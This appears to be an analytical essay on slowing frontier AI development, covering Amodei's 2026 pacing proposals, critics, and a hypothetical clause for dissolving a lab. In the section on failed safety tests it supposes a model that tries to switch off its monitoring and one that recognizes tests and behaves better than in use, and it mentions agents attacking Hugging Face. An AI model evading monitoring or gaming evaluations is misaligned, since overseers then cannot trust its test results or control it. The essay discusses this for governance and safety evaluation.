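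Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants every leading lab to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that each company first give outside evaluators the access its own employees have. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, and would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He was persuaded because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

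An industry-wide slowdown would answer the main objection to closing, because rivals would slow down too. But they would all have to agree to it, and each lab gains by racing whatever the others do, even if all would be safer going slowly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of cooperation may also break competition law, so Amodei wants government support for them.

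In November, Amodei outlined a law that would, among other things, limit how quickly companies can use new models to improve the next ones. Anthropic took some smaller steps without waiting for the law. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the weights and improve alignment. Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei said this wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

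Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a lab trained a new frontier model every 13 weeks, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research about 15 percent of the time, and a 90-day wait would do so almost all the time. Parekh also reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. Investors evidently did not regard a delay of a few weeks as a serious threat to profits, but this is weak evidence of how they would react to a long halt.

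Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He had written in September, "You need to stop the car!" His comparison assumes that the danger is close and that no developer can see it. Amodei thinks developers can learn to detect it if they have more time, and that today's models are finally capable enough for them to learn from.

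In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why the industry should regulate itself at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive proposed the rules. This is a strong objection to voluntary limits, which a company can loosen whenever they become expensive. It is weaker against a law that outsiders would enforce, though legislators would still have reason to check whether the rules favored the leading company.

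Amodei still considers pausing or stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Amodei (2026) added a promise to the last reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not specify what evidence would change Anthropic's view, or who would decide.

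### A closing clause in five parts

To turn a promise like Amodei's into a rule, a lab would have to settle at least five questions in advance. Suppose its founders adopted these terms:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Either a rival that meets published safety standards has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and is likely to do so first, or the lab's best model fails a safety test and still fails after 180 days of repairs |
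| Judge | Five outside experts with their own staff, full access to the lab and no stock in any AI company; four must agree and publish their reasons |
| Vote | The board halts frontier training within a day of the experts' finding and votes on dissolution within 90 days; the largest stockholders have signed a contract to approve it |
| Assets and weights | The lab destroys the weights of any model that failed, sells its other assets and pays its creditors before its stockholders |
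| Staff | A fund set aside in advance keeps employees on the payroll for up to two years to do safety research |

Whatever triggers the vote to dissolve, the founders can't guarantee its result. Stockholders can contract to vote a certain way, but directors generally have to use their own judgment when they vote. The members of New Zealand's suicide squad could promise their votes because they were politicians, but a company director who promised years ahead to approve a dissolution, regardless of the facts at the time, would risk a lawsuit. The founders could appoint directors who sympathize with the clause, but those directors could still change their minds.

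### If a rival nears the goal first

Suppose four of the five experts conclude that a rival has a 55 percent chance of building AGI within two years and will probably get there first. They have full access to their own lab but none to the rival's, so they must rely on its published results and what it chooses to tell them. If the rival knows about the clause, it can make a competitor close by exaggerating its progress. It can also exaggerate its safety, which the experts would find even harder to check.

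The founders could require the rival to admit the experts before the clause applies. An honest rival might refuse, because it would be showing its secrets to people who work with a competitor. The clause would then never apply, even if the rival was ahead.

Dissolution is also a poor way to help the rival. A closed lab cannot lend researchers or computing power, and if its chips were sold to pay creditors, they would go to the highest bidder, who might be less careful. If a reckless third company was close behind, the two careful labs would probably do better to combine. The merger talks between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 ended within days, so labs that wanted this option would need to settle the antitrust questions and negotiate most of the terms before a crisis.

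If both careful labs adopted the clause, each lab's experts might conclude that the other lab was ahead. Both labs would then halt training and leave the race to companies without such a clause. For this trigger, the founders should replace dissolution with a duty to stop competing and negotiate a merger.

### If the lab's own safety tests fail

The second trigger is easier to judge because the evidence is inside the lab. Suppose the test checks whether a model tries to switch off its monitoring, and the founders set a limit of one attempt in 10,000 trials. If the model makes no attempt in *n* trials, the experts can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, so they would need about 30,000 such trials to have that confidence that the model is within the limit.

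Suppose the model makes two attempts in 30,000 trials. The lab's managers say it passed because the measured rate is about 0.7 in 10,000, but the experts say it failed because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2 in 10,000. The clause has to specify who bears the burden of proof, or the dispute could last longer than the 180 days allowed for repairs. Running more trials doesn't help if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than it would in use.

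Suppose the failure is clear and the repairs do not work. The experts publish their finding, and the board halts training the next day. The halt will probably work at first, because the directors can cite evidence that OpenAI's board did not have in 2023. The finding would also give other labs a specific reason to test their own models, which could do more good than the closure if the labs train their models in similar ways.

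Opponents of the closure then have up to 90 days to act before the dissolution vote. Investors can sue, partners can offer to continue the work elsewhere, and managers can ask for one more attempt at a repair. The founders who control Anthropic's stockholder vote would have fortunes at stake, and OpenAI's foundation would need support from investors whose shares would lose most of their value.

Creditors could also go to court to stop the lab from destroying weights that might help repay them, and a government might order the lab to preserve the weights. Silent Circle acted before anyone could issue such an order, but a lab that published its finding would give officials time to respond. The lab could avoid this by destroying the weights before publishing, but then outside researchers could not check whether the experts were right. Leaving one copy with a government safety institute would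 let them check, but it would also give a dangerous model to a government that might want to use it.

The staff fund is affordable but may not be enough. A lab with 5,000 employees earning an average of $500,000 would need $5 billion for two years, far less than the largest labs raise from investors. But if an employee held stock worth $5 million before the finding, two years' salary would replace only a fifth of the loss. A rival could offer new stock on the first day, and California law generally prevents an employer from forbidding people to join a competitor. Some employees would stay because the finding convinced them, but the others would take with them much of what they had learned about training the model, even if the lab had destroyed every copy of its weights.
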